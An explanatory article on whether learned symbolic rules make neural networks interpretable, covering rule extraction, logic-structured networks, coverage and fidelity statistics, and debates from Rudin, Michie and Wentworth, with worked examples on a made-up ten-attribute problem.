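# Do learned symbolic rules make neural systems interpretable, and what do coverage statistics say about a rule set?

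## Rules, neural networks and the counts reported beside a rule

In machine learning, a rule says that if certain conditions hold, then a conclusion follows, such as "if the applicant is under 25 and has no savings, then refuse the loan". A neural network is a web of simple units, each of which multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds them up and passes the result on. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs come close to the right answers. The trained network may be accurate, but what it has learned is spread over hundreds or thousands of weights, often far more, and nobody can read it off them. Since the late 1980s, researchers have tried to combine rules and networks, either by translating a trained network into rules or by designing networks whose weights amount to rules. They often print counts beside each rule, showing how many samples it applied to and how many of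 those it got right.

### Rules, rule sets and rule lists

*Rule Learning in a Nutshell* (Fürnkranz, 2012) sets out the standard vocabulary. A sample is a single case, such as a patient or a loan application. Attributes describe it, and a label gives its true class. The *body* of a rule is its set of conditions, joined by "and", and the *head* is its conclusion, usually a class. When a sample meets every condition in the body, the rule covers it and predicts the class in the head; otherwise the rule makes no prediction.

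Few problems can be captured in one rule, so learning programs produce several. In an unordered *rule set*, several rules can cover the same sample and disagree, so the system needs a way to resolve conflicts. Fürnkranz's textbook example lists 18 people and the type of car each one drives. One of them, a married man with a university education and no children, is covered by two rules that predict different cars. A *rule list* avoids such conflicts by checking the rules in order. The first rule whose conditions hold decides, and a default rule at the end handles any remaining samples. A rule in a list therefore can't be read on its own, because the third rule, for example, applies only if the first two did not. Some systems instead let every applicable rule add points for or against each class, and choose the class with the highest total. The individual rules look much the same on the page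 in all three arrangements.

Take a made-up problem with ten binary attributes, x1 to x10, each either 0 or 1. The label is positive when at least two of x1, x2 and x3 are 1, and negative otherwise. The other seven attributes have no bearing on it. Researchers call a condition of this "at least m out of n" kind an M-of-N rule, and it translates into ordinary rules without loss:

- if x1 = 1 and x2 = 1, then positive
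- if x1 = 1 and x3 = 1, then positive
- if x2 = 1 and x3 = 1, then positive
- otherwise, negative

### Extracting rules from a trained network

The older way to get rules from a neural system is to extract them from a network after ordinary training. *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) reviews 89 papers and dates the first method to 1988. Many more followed in the 1990s. Towell and Shavlik wrote approximate expert knowledge into a network as rules, trained the network on examples, and then extracted refined rules from it. Craven and Shavlik (1993), in *Learning Symbolic Rules Using Artificial Neural Networks*, found that their extracted rules generalised better than those produced by C4.5, a standard symbolic learner. The field then declined, possibly because neural networks went out of fashion, and revived when people began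 to worry about opaque models again.

Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, illustrates rule extraction on a network small enough to work through by hand. It has five binary inputs, labelled a to e here, with weights 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4, and one output unit that switches on when the weighted sum exceeds 9. Inputs a and b together contribute 10, which is enough if e is off, so "if a and b and not e, then on" holds for any values of c and d. "If a and c and not e, then on" holds for the same reason, since b and c have equal weights. "If a and b and c, then on" is also valid, because the three inputs contribute 14, and the sum is still 10 when e is on. The unit stays off for every input these three rules don't cover, so they describe the network completely.

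Extracting rules is harder when the network has hidden layers. *Decompositional* methods still go unit by unit, finding rules for each hidden unit and chaining them together. *Pedagogical* methods look only at which outputs the network gives for which inputs. *Eclectic* methods combine the two. One could test every possible rule against the network, but the number of candidates grows quickly with the number of attributes. Each binary attribute can appear in a rule's body as a 1, appear as a 0, or be absent, so n attributes give 3^n possible bodies, or 59,049 for the ten attributes of the made-up problem.

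TREPAN, the main algorithm in Craven's thesis and also the subject of a paper by Craven and Shavlik, avoids that enumeration. It generates inputs, records the network's output for each, and grows a decision tree that reproduces those outputs. Each path from the root of the tree to a leaf is a rule. In *NeuroRule*, Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen (2026) also fit rules to a network's outputs, but they use artificial evolution. They mutate and recombine a population of rule sets over 200 generations, favouring those whose outputs match the network's. When they also rewarded brevity, the rule sets for one version of a breast-cancer task shrank from an average of about 39 conditions to 1.5, while accuracy on held-out samples from the middle of the data stayed at 94.7%.

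A rule about single pixels would be useless, so image networks need an extra step. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes NeSyFOLD, a system that converts the activity of a trained network's kernels (its learned pattern detectors) into a table of ones and zeros and passes the table to a symbolic rule learner. Each condition in the resulting rules refers to a kernel, so a reader still has to find out what that kernel responds to.

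### Building the rules into the network

The alternative is a network whose structure reads as logic from the start. Perreault, Inoue and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Logic Networks for Interpretable Classification*, point out that this is close to where the field began: McCulloch and Pitts justified the first artificial neural networks, in 1943, by their ability to model AND and OR. In Perreault and colleagues' own design, units in one layer compute ANDs of the inputs and units in the next compute ORs of those ANDs. Leaving aside negated inputs and a correction for missing data, an AND unit with inputs c₁, c₂, ... and weights A₁, A₂, ... outputs the product of the terms

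1 − Aⱼ(1 − cⱼ).

In the AND unit's product, an input with weight 0 contributes a factor of 1 and has no effect, while an input with weight 1 contributes its own value. A single 0 among the inputs with weight 1 therefore makes the product 0, as "and" requires. The OR unit outputs 1 minus the product of the terms 1 − Oⱼcⱼ, where the Oⱼ are its weights and the cⱼ its inputs, so it outputs 1 if any input with weight 1 has the value 1.

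Three AND units and one OR unit are enough for the made-up problem. One AND unit has weight 1 on x1 and x2, another on x1 and x3, and the last on x2 and x3. The OR unit has weight 1 on each AND unit. The network is made of the rules themselves, so they don't need to be extracted.

Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes weights in small steps and does not by itself produce zeros and ones, whereas a condition is either in a rule or out of it. Perreault and colleagues let the weights take fractional values during training and interpret a weight of 0.9 as a 90% belief that the input is a necessary condition. They then round the weights to whole numbers, which can change the unit's output. Before rounding, an AND unit with a weight of 1 on x1 and 0.9 on x2 outputs 0.1 when x1 is 1 and x2 is 0, while the rule "x1 and x2" gives 0.

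Other systems handle this differently. In *Differentiable Rule Induction from Raw Sequence Inputs* (2026), the non-zero entries in a row of a weight matrix pick out the conditions in a rule's body. *A Foundation Model for Zero-Shot Logical Rule Induction* (2026) uses as a baseline "neural DNF" networks, which approximate AND and OR with smooth curves. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026), in *What Do Differentiable Rule Learners Need?*, survey several more, including learners that run a discrete and a continuous model side by side and learners that start out smooth and harden during training.

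They also generated rules at random, held them fixed, and trained only the weights of the rules' votes. This was more accurate than every published gradient-trained rule learner in their tests. Their own system, FLARE, learns the conditions as well, and on a collection of 42 datasets it comes within about one point of tuned gradient-boosted trees, a strong conventional method. So a learner with readable rules need not predict much worse than an opaque one, but its accuracy is weak evidence that the individual conditions were well chosen.

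Rules extracted from a neural network are separate from it, so the two can disagree. If the rules are built into the network, this can't happen as long as people use the rounded version.

### What the counts count

For any one rule, each sample falls into one of four cells.

| | Head true | Head false |
|---|---|---|
| Body true | *a*: applicable and satisfied | *b*: applicable, not satisfied |
| Body false | *c*: not applicable | *d*: not applicable |

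A sample is *applicable* if it meets every condition in the body, and *satisfied* if the head is also true. There are a + b applicable samples, of which a are satisfied. The *coverage* of a rule is the number of applicable samples, or their share of all samples. The *satisfaction ratio* is a / (a + b). Fürnkranz calls it precision and notes that it is also called "confidence" and "rule accuracy". The *base rate* is the share of all samples for which the head is true, (a + c) / (a + b + c + d). Many other measures of rule quality combine the same four numbers.

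Suppose the made-up problem has 40 samples, five for each of the eight possible combinations of x1, x2 and x3. Four of the combinations contain at least two 1s, so 20 samples are positive and the base rate is 1/2. The rule "if x1 and x2, then positive" applies to the two combinations in which x1 and x2 are both 1. These account for ten samples, all positive. The cells are therefore a = 10, b = 0, c = 10 and d = 20, the coverage is 25% and the satisfaction ratio is 100%.

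In formal logic, an "if ... then" statement is true whenever its "if" part is false. By that standard the rule holds on all 40 samples, but on 30 of them only because its body is false. This is called *vacuous satisfaction*, and the satisfaction ratio excludes it by dividing only by the number of applicable samples.

Coverage matters in practice because even rules proven to match a network can leave many of its inputs uncovered. In *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*, Thrun extracted rules from a network that modelled a robot arm, to tell which joint positions were safe and which would drive the arm into the table. His method proves that each rule agrees with the network wherever the rule applies. One simple rule, with upper limits on two joint angles, covered 17.1% of all possible positions. The first ten rules covered 30.2% on average, and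 10,000 rules covered only 84.4%, because the boundary between safe and unsafe positions is curved and the remaining rules had to fit into ever smaller regions beside it.

Two further measures apply to a complete predictor, which gives an output for every sample. *Accuracy* is the share of samples on which the output equals the true label. The rule "if x1 and x2, then positive", with "otherwise, negative" as its default, is right on 30 of the 40 samples, so its accuracy is 75%. Adding the other two correct rules raises the accuracy to 100%. *Fidelity* is the share of samples on which a rule set gives the same output as the network it describes, whether or not that output is right.

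A rule set's accuracy can differ from its fidelity to a network. For example, a badly trained network might output "positive" whenever x1 is 1. The full set of correct rules has an accuracy of 100% but a fidelity to this network of 75%. The crude rule "if x1, then positive", with the same default, has a fidelity of 100% and an accuracy of 75%. The crude rule is therefore the better choice for someone who wants to learn about the network rather than the problem.

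Real figures usually fall in between. In Craven's experiments on diagnosing faults in telephone lines, an ensemble of twenty networks was right on 65.3% of test cases, and the tree that TREPAN extracted from it was right on 63.3%. The tree and the ensemble agreed on 89.3%. Authors do not always distinguish accuracy from fidelity. Kodavanti and colleagues guide their evolutionary search with a measure they call "accuracy", but it is the share of inputs on which the rule set and the network agree, which is fidelity. In their result tables, they use "accuracy" in its ordinary sense.

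### Training, validation and test samples

A rule that fits the samples it came from may fail on others, so researchers divide their data. The learning program derives rules from the *training set*. Researchers then use a *validation set* to help choose among the candidate rules, and a *test set* to measure the final choice once. In Fürnkranz's car data, two of the rules have no exceptions among the 18 people in the training set, but each misclassifies one of the six people in the test set, an error that could not be predicted from the training counts.

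Let the made-up problem have a validation set as well, of 16 samples, two for each combination of x1, x2 and x3. The base rate is again 1/2. For the seven irrelevant attributes, a fair coin decides each value in each sample, in training and validation alike. Now suppose that a learning program returns two rules with these counts:

| Rule | Training: satisfied / applicable | Validation: satisfied / applicable | Satisfaction ratio in both |
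|---|---|---|---|
| if x1 = 1 and x2 = 1, then positive | 10 / 10 | 4 / 4 | 100% |
| if x4 = 1 and x5 = 1 and x6 = 1, then positive | 5 / 5 | 2 / 2 | 100% |

The rule on x1 and x2 is true by construction. The rule on x4, x5 and x6 is an accident of the coin tosses, and on new samples it would be right about half the time, no better than the base rate. The two rules have identical satisfaction ratios, and the validation set has not distinguished them. Their coverage differs, and Fürnkranz observes that a rule is more reliable the more samples it covers and the more those samples lean towards one class. That is a reason to trust the accidental rule somewhat less, but hardly enough to reject it. Someone who did not know the labelling formula would see two short, readable rules with no recorded exceptions.

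Whether rules like these make the neural system that produced them interpretable depends on their fidelity to the network, their *comprehensibility* (how accurately people can apply them to new cases after studying them briefly) and their *grounding* (the link between a symbol such as x1 and the feature of the world it is supposed to stand for). A separate question is how much evidence counts of 10 out of 10 and 4 out of 4 provide for a rule, given that coin tosses can produce 5 out of 5 and 2 out of 2.

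## Four views on whether learned rules make a neural system interpretable

Researchers who disagree about whether rules make a neural system interpretable often mean different things by "interpretable". *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) notes that many papers call their models interpretable without arguing for it. It distinguishes transparency, where a person can see how the model itself works, from post-hoc explanation, where someone explains a model without changing it. Learned rules can be used for either purpose.

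Some researchers hold that learned rules make a neural system interpretable if people can read them. Others also want the network to behave as the rules predict, people to perform better with the rules than without them, or an account of what the symbols in the rules refer to. Some people hold more than one of these views.

### Where the rules sit in the system

How much each demand matters depends on what the rules are used for. In the simplest set-up, the rules *replace* the network. In the made-up problem, they take in the ten attributes and give the answer. Perreault and colleagues' network of AND and OR units is an example of this set-up, since after rounding, the network is itself the set of rules.

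In a second set-up, nobody has recorded the attributes, and the system receives photographs of a panel of ten lamps instead. A neural network works out which lamps are lit, and the rules are applied to its output. In a third set-up, an ordinary network takes in the ten attributes and makes the decision itself, while the rules only describe the network, as TREPAN's trees do.

*Symbols and Neurons* (Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano, 2026) reviews 273 studies from January 2017 to June 2025 that combine symbols with deep learning to provide explanations. It finds that each arrangement tends to fail differently. Symbolic descriptions of a network can stop matching what the network does, or stop holding when the data change. When rules are applied to the output of a perception system, a mistake in turning the input into symbols affects all the reasoning that follows.

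Their own classification cuts the field slightly differently. They count 79 studies that extract symbols from a trained network and 123 "hybrids", in which symbolic reasoning is part of the model's computation. Hybrids include both rules on top of perception and rules built into a network's layers. The remaining 71 studies inject known rules during training, often by adding a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

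L(θ) + λ · L_sym(θ; C)

Here θ is the network's weights, L is its ordinary error, L_sym measures how badly it violates the rules C, and λ sets how much a violation counts. A network trained this way need not contain any rules that a person can read. The penalty makes violations rarer but doesn't rule them out. So injection is mainly a way to shape a network, and is less relevant to whether people can interpret it.

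The number of studies on extraction has stopped growing, with 37 in 2020–2022 and 35 from 2023 to mid-2025, while the number on hybrids rose from 46 to 69. The review drew almost entirely on highly ranked journals and conferences, so these figures may not hold for the whole field.

### Rules that people can read, edit and verify

In 1988 the AI researcher Donald Michie proposed three criteria for machine learning. A system meets the *weak* criterion if its predictions improve with more data. To meet the *strong* criterion, it must also express what it has learned in symbolic form. To meet the *ultra-strong* criterion, it must also teach what it has learned to a person, who must then perform better than someone who studied only the training data. An ordinary neural network meets only the weak criterion, however accurate it is, whereas a neural rule learner also meets the strong one because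 it outputs symbolic rules. People who think readable rules are enough are in effect requiring only the strong criterion.

One view is that learned rules are enough to make a neural system interpretable, because people can read a written rule but not a weight. Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2019), in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, criticise this view but describe its appeal well. Experts who know nothing about machine learning can read a rule, and a single rule is often easier to grasp than the whole rule set. The rule set explains the entire model, while the rule that fires on a sample explains that one decision.

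Debot, Giannini and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept-Based Memory Reasoning*, add editing and formal proof to the list of advantages. Their system, the Concept-based Memory Reasoner (CMR), classifies images using two neural networks and a learned rulebook. One network, the concept encoder, estimates which concepts are present in the image, such as "red" or "round". The other, the rule selector, takes in the image and picks a rule from the rulebook. Ordinary logic then applies that rule to the concepts to give the answer. In each rule, every concept must be present, must be absent, or is irrelevant. An expert can read the whole rulebook, add rules, or stop a rule from using a concept, for instance to remove a bias.

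The proofs work as follows. Suppose the rulebook holds two rules, one that requires concept c₁ and one that requires c₁ without c₂. The selector picks exactly one of them, so the prediction is positive if and only if

(s₁ ∧ c₁) ∨ (s₂ ∧ c₁ ∧ ¬c₂)

is true, where ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or", ¬ means "not", and s₁ and s₂ record which rule the selector picked. Both halves contain c₁. The system therefore never predicts "positive" when the encoder reports that c₁ is absent, whatever the image and whichever rule the selector picks. Standard software can check such properties before anyone deploys the system, which tests on samples can't match, because samples never include every input.

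A reader can check the rules for the made-up problem by eye in the same way. None of the three positive rules applies when x1 and x2 are both 0, so the prediction is then always negative. Establishing this for an opaque network by trial would require running all 256 inputs with those two values, and testing every possible input is impossible with photographs. People who hold this view consider a system successful if they can read every rule, change any of them and prove properties like this one.

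Debot and colleagues also prove a theorem that suggests readable rules may not be enough to make a system interpretable. They consider a rulebook with three rules: one that is always true, one that requires every concept to be present, and one that requires every concept to be absent. With these, the selector can produce any answer, regardless of the concepts. For a positive answer, it picks the rule that is always true. For a negative answer, it picks whichever of the other two is false for that image. The rulebook is readable, but the answer is determined entirely by the selector, which is an ordinary neural network.

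Checking the rulebook would expose this extreme case. An always-true rule permits a positive answer for every combination of concepts, so a property like "never predict 'apple' when 'blue' is present" would fail. Milder cases are harder to spot, because all the rules might be sensible while the selector's choice between them still depends on something in the image that no concept captures. In response, Debot and colleagues train the rules to resemble the concept patterns on which the selector uses them, but they concede that the selector's interpretability depends on the rules the system learns.

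Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, wants readable models too, but only if they do the deciding. For decisions such as bail and parole, she argues, people should use an interpretable model in place of the opaque one, which makes a separate explanation unnecessary. She calls it a myth that this must cost accuracy, particularly when the data are structured and the attributes are meaningful. Her main example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. COMPAS needs more than 130 factors. An algorithm called CORELS found the following rule list in data from Broward County, Florida:

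- if aged 18–20 and male, then predict arrest within two years
- otherwise, if aged 21–23 with two or three prior offences, then predict arrest
- otherwise, if more than three prior offences, then predict arrest
- otherwise, predict no arrest

On the Broward County data, COMPAS and the rule list had similar rates of each kind of error. CORELS looks for the list that minimises

(share of training samples misclassified) + λ × (number of rules).

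If λ is 0.01, an extra rule must reduce the training error by at least one percentage point to be worth adding. Finding the best possible list is computationally hard in general, but CORELS solved this problem in under a minute.

The comparison is limited evidence about neural networks because, as Rudin herself points out, COMPAS is not a product of machine learning. Its documentation suggests that it would be interpretable if the company published it, but it is a trade secret. The near-parity that Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez found between their rule learner and boosted trees is more relevant, as is Rudin's experience with predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid. There, different algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, but interpreting the results helped her team correct the data, which improved the predictions much more. All of this evidence comes from tables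 of meaningful attributes, however. For images, Rudin claims only that designers can build in *some* forms of interpretability without losing accuracy.

### Rules that match the network

Rules that only describe a network can be readable and still wrong about it. Rudin argues that an explanation that matched the original model completely would be equivalent to it and could replace it, and that any other explanation is wrong somewhere. If the explanations agree with the model 90% of the time, one in ten is wrong, and the user does not know which.

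Craven's five-input network fits the first half of the dilemma, because three rules describe it completely and nobody needs the network after that. The second half is less secure, because it assumes that an explanation has to cover every input. The rules that Thrun extracted from his robot-arm network cover only some inputs, but they provably agree with the network on those. Stan and colleagues describe a similar aim in the older literature on extraction, where a complete set of rules for a large network may never be found, but each rule should at least be true of the network. An incomplete rule set of this kind doesn't mislead anyone who knows which inputs it covers.

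Rudin also objects that a description can reproduce a model's outputs while using different attributes, so agreement on samples doesn't show that the description is faithful to the model. Most models that predict re-arrest depend on age and criminal history and not explicitly on race. Both are correlated with race in the datasets she has seen, so a rule that predicts arrest because a person is black could match the outputs fairly well and still misstate what the model computes. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake when it fitted a linear model that depended on race to COMPAS and concluded that COMPAS depended on race too. She would rather call such approximations "summaries of predictions" than explanations.

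The same thing can happen in the made-up problem. Suppose that x4 had been a copy of x1 in every sample, and that a network had learned to use only x1, x2 and x3. The rule "if x4 = 1 and x2 = 1, then positive" would agree with the network on every sample it covered. But if x4 and x2 were 1 and x1 and x3 were 0, the network would answer negative and the rule would answer positive. A proof over all possible inputs, like Thrun's, would reveal this disagreement, whereas a test on more samples of the same kind would not. People who hold this view therefore want rules that predict the network's output on inputs unlike those in the data and that use the same attributes as the network.

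Fidelity matters even more to someone who wants to change the network, because an inaccurate description may lead them to correct a fault that the network doesn't have. Editing the description also doesn't change the network itself. *A neurosymbolic approach to AI alignment* instead proposes a cycle in which a user queries a trained network in formal logic, rejects any behaviour they object to, and turns the correction into a constraint for further training. For example, a user could check whether people at the same level of risk get the same outcome whichever group they belong to. The paper argues for logic because ordinary language is too ambiguous to test and then impose. The proposal makes rules useful for changing a network as well as understanding it, but someone still has to check whether the retrained network satisfies the constraint.

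These problems don't arise when the rules replace the network. When the rules sit on top of a perception network, they make only part of the system interpretable. Stein, Velingker and colleagues (2025), in *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models*, write that in such systems the symbolic program offers "a faithful explanation of the output". That is true of the step from symbols to answer, because the program carries it out, but how the network arrived at the symbols is as opaque as before.

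### Rules that help people

Michie's ultra-strong criterion requires people who learn the rules to then perform better than people who had only the data. For the made-up problem, a researcher could give one group the 40 training samples and another group the rules, take the materials away, and ask everyone to label new samples. The rules pass if the people who studied them make fewer mistakes. The argument for such a test is that people want interpretability for some purpose, and whether a rule set serves that purpose depends on the people as well as the rules, since a logician and a loan officer may differ greatly in what they learn from the same list.

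The ultra-strong criterion requires more than comprehensibility. Most people could probably apply the accidental rule on x4, x5 and x6 to new cases almost without error, so it would count as highly comprehensible. But it would fail Michie's test because it would not help them find the true labels. A true rule can also fail if the pattern is so obvious that people spot it in the data unaided.

Fürnkranz and colleagues share the concern with people but think that "interpretable" covers several different things. They complain that researchers take the interpretability of rules for granted and often equate it with brevity. Instead, they distinguish:

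- *syntactic* interpretability, which is whether a user can understand and apply the model
- *epistemic* interpretability, which is whether it fits what the user already knows
- *pragmatic* interpretability, which is whether it serves the user's purpose.

A model that has the temperature rising on odd-numbered days and falling on even-numbered ones is easy to apply but doesn't fit what we know about weather. Predicting that tomorrow will be about as warm as today is also easy, and it fits experience, but few people would accept it as an explanation of a forecast. On this view, a model needs syntactic interpretability before it can have epistemic interpretability, and it needs both before it can have much pragmatic value. Tests of how well people apply rules to new cases mainly measure syntactic interpretability, so an expert might not accept, or be able to use, a rule set that does well on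 them.

If rules must fit prior knowledge, a true rule that contradicts what experts believe would score badly, even though one reason to extract rules from an accurate network is to learn something experts did not know. Fürnkranz and colleagues use "plausibility" to mean roughly how likely a user is to accept a model as an explanation, and they report that people in their study showed no general preference for shorter rules. That is useful when designing rules for people to read, but a user can accept a rule that the network doesn't follow, so user acceptance doesn't establish fidelity.

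### Rules whose symbols refer to something

All of this assumes that the reader knows what the conditions in a rule refer to. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, challenged that assumption in a 2022 post, *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*. His example is a small causal diagram in which the season affects the rain and the sprinkler, either of which can make the pavement wet and therefore slippery. Wentworth argues that the diagram looks easy to understand mostly because of its labels. The mathematics doesn't depend on them, and the same code could model how the season, room temperature and exercise affect someone's sleep. Replacing every label with a random string leaves the model's content unchanged but makes it much harder to follow.

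The made-up problem supports his view. Anyone can apply its rules, but without knowing what they are about, because x1 is only a name. If we renamed the first three attributes "fever", "cough" and "rash", the rules would look like medical knowledge, even though the calculations would be the same.

Wentworth anticipates the complaint that this is unfair because logical models were never meant to connect labels to the world. He agrees that they weren't, but says interpretability is all about making that connection. For a neural network, a typical success would be finding a neuron that responds reliably and specifically to trees. For a logical model, the equivalent would be taking a variable, ignoring its name, and working out what it tracks in the world. He thinks people are no better at this for logical models than for neural networks. He even sees an advantage in neurons having no labels,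 since nobody is then tempted to think they know what a symbol means.

Commenters on the post objected that people ground the symbols in such models. An engineer who writes a decision tree by hand chooses what each symbol stands for and defines how it relates to the inputs, but nobody does this for the units of a trained network. Wentworth answered that large programs written by people have the same problem. Their variables often stop matching what they are supposed to represent, and many ordinary bugs are mismatches of this kind. He accepted that, for a system of a given size, the problem is much worse when a learning process generates it. When a commenter took this as a concession that deep learning is less interpretable, Wentworth replied that the comparison has to be between systems that can do the same things. A logical model that could do what deep learning does would be far too big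 to write by hand, so a learning process would have to generate it too, and nobody would have given its symbols meanings.

A later review of the post called its point true and important but its title too strong. A model that solves a problem with 5 unlabelled parameters is easier to interpret than one that needs 5,000, but if the two models need a trillion and a quadrillion, neither is interpretable in practice. Another commenter pointed out that a logical or probabilistic model at least restricts how the system can reach its answers, which leaves less for a person to inspect. Wentworth partly accepted this.

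How strongly Wentworth's argument applies to learned rules depends largely on where the symbols come from. In the CORELS list, "age" and "prior offences" are dataset columns whose contents people chose, so the argument has little force, even though the records may contain mistakes. It applies fully to NeSyFOLD, whose rules refer to a network's learned pattern detectors. Systems that apply rules to the output of a perception network fall in between. CMR learns its concepts from images labelled with those concepts. Many other systems get labels only for the final answer, and Stein and colleagues found that networks trained this way can reach right answers through wrong symbols. Someone who holds Wentworth's view would want evidence that a symbol tracks what its name suggests, on new inputs as well as familiar ones, before calling the rules interpretable.

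### What researchers measure, and what would change minds

Researchers test some of these positions more often than others. In the studies that Stan and colleagues reviewed, rule sets and decision trees are still the most common form of explanation, but logical formulas and programs are becoming more common in work on language and planning. Evaluation methods vary widely. Papers on extraction tend to report fidelity, coverage and rule-set size, while few studies involve human subjects.

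Stan and colleagues say that symbolic form does not guarantee interpretability, which also depends on the size of the rule set and how the rules are written and presented. They also list improved interpretability among the benefits of symbolic methods, reasoning that people readily understand rules and concepts. That benefit is mostly an assumption, because there are so few human studies. They recommend that researchers report fidelity alongside accuracy and include user studies when the stakes are high.

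Part of the disagreement is over how to use the word "interpretable", and no experiment will end it. The rest turns on questions of fact:

- Can rules short enough to read match a network closely, on unfamiliar inputs as well as on samples like the training data? If they can, Rudin's case against explaining opaque models loses much of its force. If only very long rule sets manage it, readability and fidelity pull in opposite directions.
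- Do people who study learned rules make better decisions than people who study the data, and do they notice when a rule is wrong?
- When a network learns its own symbols, how often do they track what their names suggest? Frequent failures would support Wentworth, and would count against rules on top of perception even where every rule is correct.
- How many rules and symbols does a useful system need? Wentworth and his critics are not far apart on small models with labelled inputs, or on enormous ones without labels. They differ over what lies between, and over whether logical models would stay readable as they grew.
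- Does replacing the network with rules cost accuracy when the input is an image or a recording and not a table?

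## Do the rules describe what the network computes?

A rule set that only describes a network can differ from it, and so can rules made by rounding the network's weights. Comparing their accuracy on the same task, as researchers often do, isn't enough to detect this, because two predictors can be equally accurate and make different mistakes.

### Accuracy and fidelity

Suppose that a network and a rule set are each right on 90% of samples in a task with two classes. If they go wrong on the same samples, they agree everywhere, since there is only one wrong answer to give. If they never go wrong on the same sample, they disagree on 10% + 10% of samples and agree on only 80%. In general, if their accuracies are p and q, their fidelity can lie anywhere between

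p + q − 1 and 1 − |p − q|.

The range of possible fidelity widens as accuracy falls. In the made-up problem, the rule "if x1 and x2, then positive", with "otherwise, negative" as its default, is right on 75% of samples. A badly trained network that outputs "positive" whenever x3 is 1 is also right on 75%, but the two agree on only 50%, the rate expected by chance. In Craven's telephone-fault experiment, the accuracies of the ensemble and the extracted tree were consistent with any fidelity from 28.6% to 98%. Comparing their outputs directly gave the actual figure of 89.3%.

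In *xDNN(ASP)*, Trieu and Son (2026) instead infer fidelity from accuracy. Their system translates a network into rules one layer at a time, starting at the output. It records the activity of the last hidden layer on the training samples and passes it to C5.0, a successor to C4.5, which finds rules such as "if unit 0 is at most −0.37, then class 0". For each threshold in those rules, the system runs C5.0 on the layer below to find when the unit meets that threshold, and it repeats this process down to the inputs. In a toy network that detects whether exactly one of two inputs is 1, the rules lead back through one unit in each hidden layer to the correct condition for class 0, which is that the two inputs are equal.

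Trieu and Son then used 1,000 samples with ten attributes, only two of which affected the label. The best network classified 96.3% of test samples correctly, and its rules classified 94% correctly. When three attributes affected the label, the most accurate rules classified 83.4% correctly, and the network they came from classified 91.9% correctly. Trieu and Son define fidelity by comparing such accuracies, and they call the close match on the first dataset "high fidelity".

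For that dataset the inference is fairly safe, because the two accuracies put the fidelity between 90.3% and 97.7%. On the harder dataset, the fidelity could be anywhere from 75.3% to 91.5%, so the rules might disagree with the network on anywhere from about one sample in twelve to one in four. Running both on the test samples and counting the matches would give the actual fidelity with little effort.

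### What rounding the weights loses

Neural DNF models show where in the translation the loss occurs. DNF stands for "disjunctive normal form", an OR of several ANDs. The inputs are 1 for true and −1 for false, and an AND unit with weights wᵢ outputs

tanh(Σ wᵢxᵢ + max|wᵢ| − Σ|wᵢ|),

where tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1, and an output above 0 counts as true. If every weight is 6, −6 or 0, the unit is an exact AND. When each input has the same sign as its weight, the total in the brackets is 6. A single mismatch lowers the total by 12, to −6, and the unit outputs false. A weight of −6 therefore means "not", and a weight of 0 means that the input is irrelevant.

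However, training leaves weights of all sizes. Baugh, Cingillioglu and Russo (2023), in *Neuro-symbolic Rule Learning in Real-world Classification Tasks*, turn them into rules in stages. They first *prune* the trained model, setting weights to 0 where this hardly affects performance, and usually retrain the remaining weights. They then *threshold* the weights by using the validation set to choose a cut-off, changing every weight with a larger absolute value to 6 or −6, and setting the rest to 0. Finally, they *extract* the rules by reading off the conditions that remain.

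They tried this on synthetic data, generating 10,000 noise-free samples from random rules and leaving out the retraining. The table gives scores on 2,000 test samples. A score of 1 means the model predicted only the correct class for every sample. Missing the correct class or predicting extra ones lowers the score.

| Synthetic task | After training | After pruning | After thresholding | Extracted rules |
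|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 classes | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.981 | 0.974 |
| 25 classes | 0.995 | 0.991 | 0.227 | 0.226 |

These scores compare outputs with true labels, so they measure accuracy. But a network that scores 1.000 gives the true label on practically every test sample, so comparing the rules with the labels is nearly the same as comparing them with the network. The three-class rules' score of 0.974 is therefore also a good estimate of their fidelity.

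With 25 classes, thresholding removes most of the performance. In the 2023 paper, Baugh and colleagues suggest this is because the rounded model no longer picks exactly one class, a constraint that an extra layer enforces during training. They found the same pattern on a dataset of bird species, where people had recorded attributes such as bill colour. The network scored 1.000 however many species there were. The rules matched it for up to 20 species, but their score fell to 0.933 for 25 and 0.225 for 200. The data were easy to classify, because the preprocessing gives all birds of a species identical attributes, and an ordinary decision tree also made no mistakes.

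Occasionally the rules do better than the network. On a task with three labels for space-shuttle reports, the network scored 0.745 and the rules 0.754. The higher score is useful for classifying reports, but it also shows that the rules and the network label some reports differently.

*Disentangling Neural Disjunctive Normal Form Models* (Baugh, Perreault and colleagues, 2025) traces part of the loss to units that no single AND can describe. Its example is a unit with five inputs, weighted −6, −2, −2, 2 and −6. The unit outputs true only if inputs 1 and 5 are false and at least two of the following hold: input 2 is false, input 3 is false, input 4 is true. The three small weights encode the same kind of "at least two of three" condition as the made-up problem. The unit outputs true for four of the 32 possible input combinations. Thresholding with a low cut-off keeps all five conditions, and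 the resulting rule is true for only one combination. A higher cut-off keeps only the conditions on inputs 1 and 5, and that rule is true for eight.

They solve this by writing several rules for such a unit. Some conditions can fail without switching the unit off if their weights add up to less than half the largest weight. Here the largest weight is 6, so the limit is 3, and any one of the three small conditions can fail, but not two. The method finds the largest sets of conditions that can fail together and, for each set, writes one rule that omits those conditions. The resulting three rules match the unit on all 32 inputs.

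This method lost less performance than thresholding on nine of ten datasets. On a mushroom dataset, the average drop in F1 (a score that combines precision with the share of positives found) was 0.029, compared with 0.316 for thresholding. On Covertype, a more complex dataset, the drop was slightly larger, at 0.043 compared with 0.036 for thresholding.

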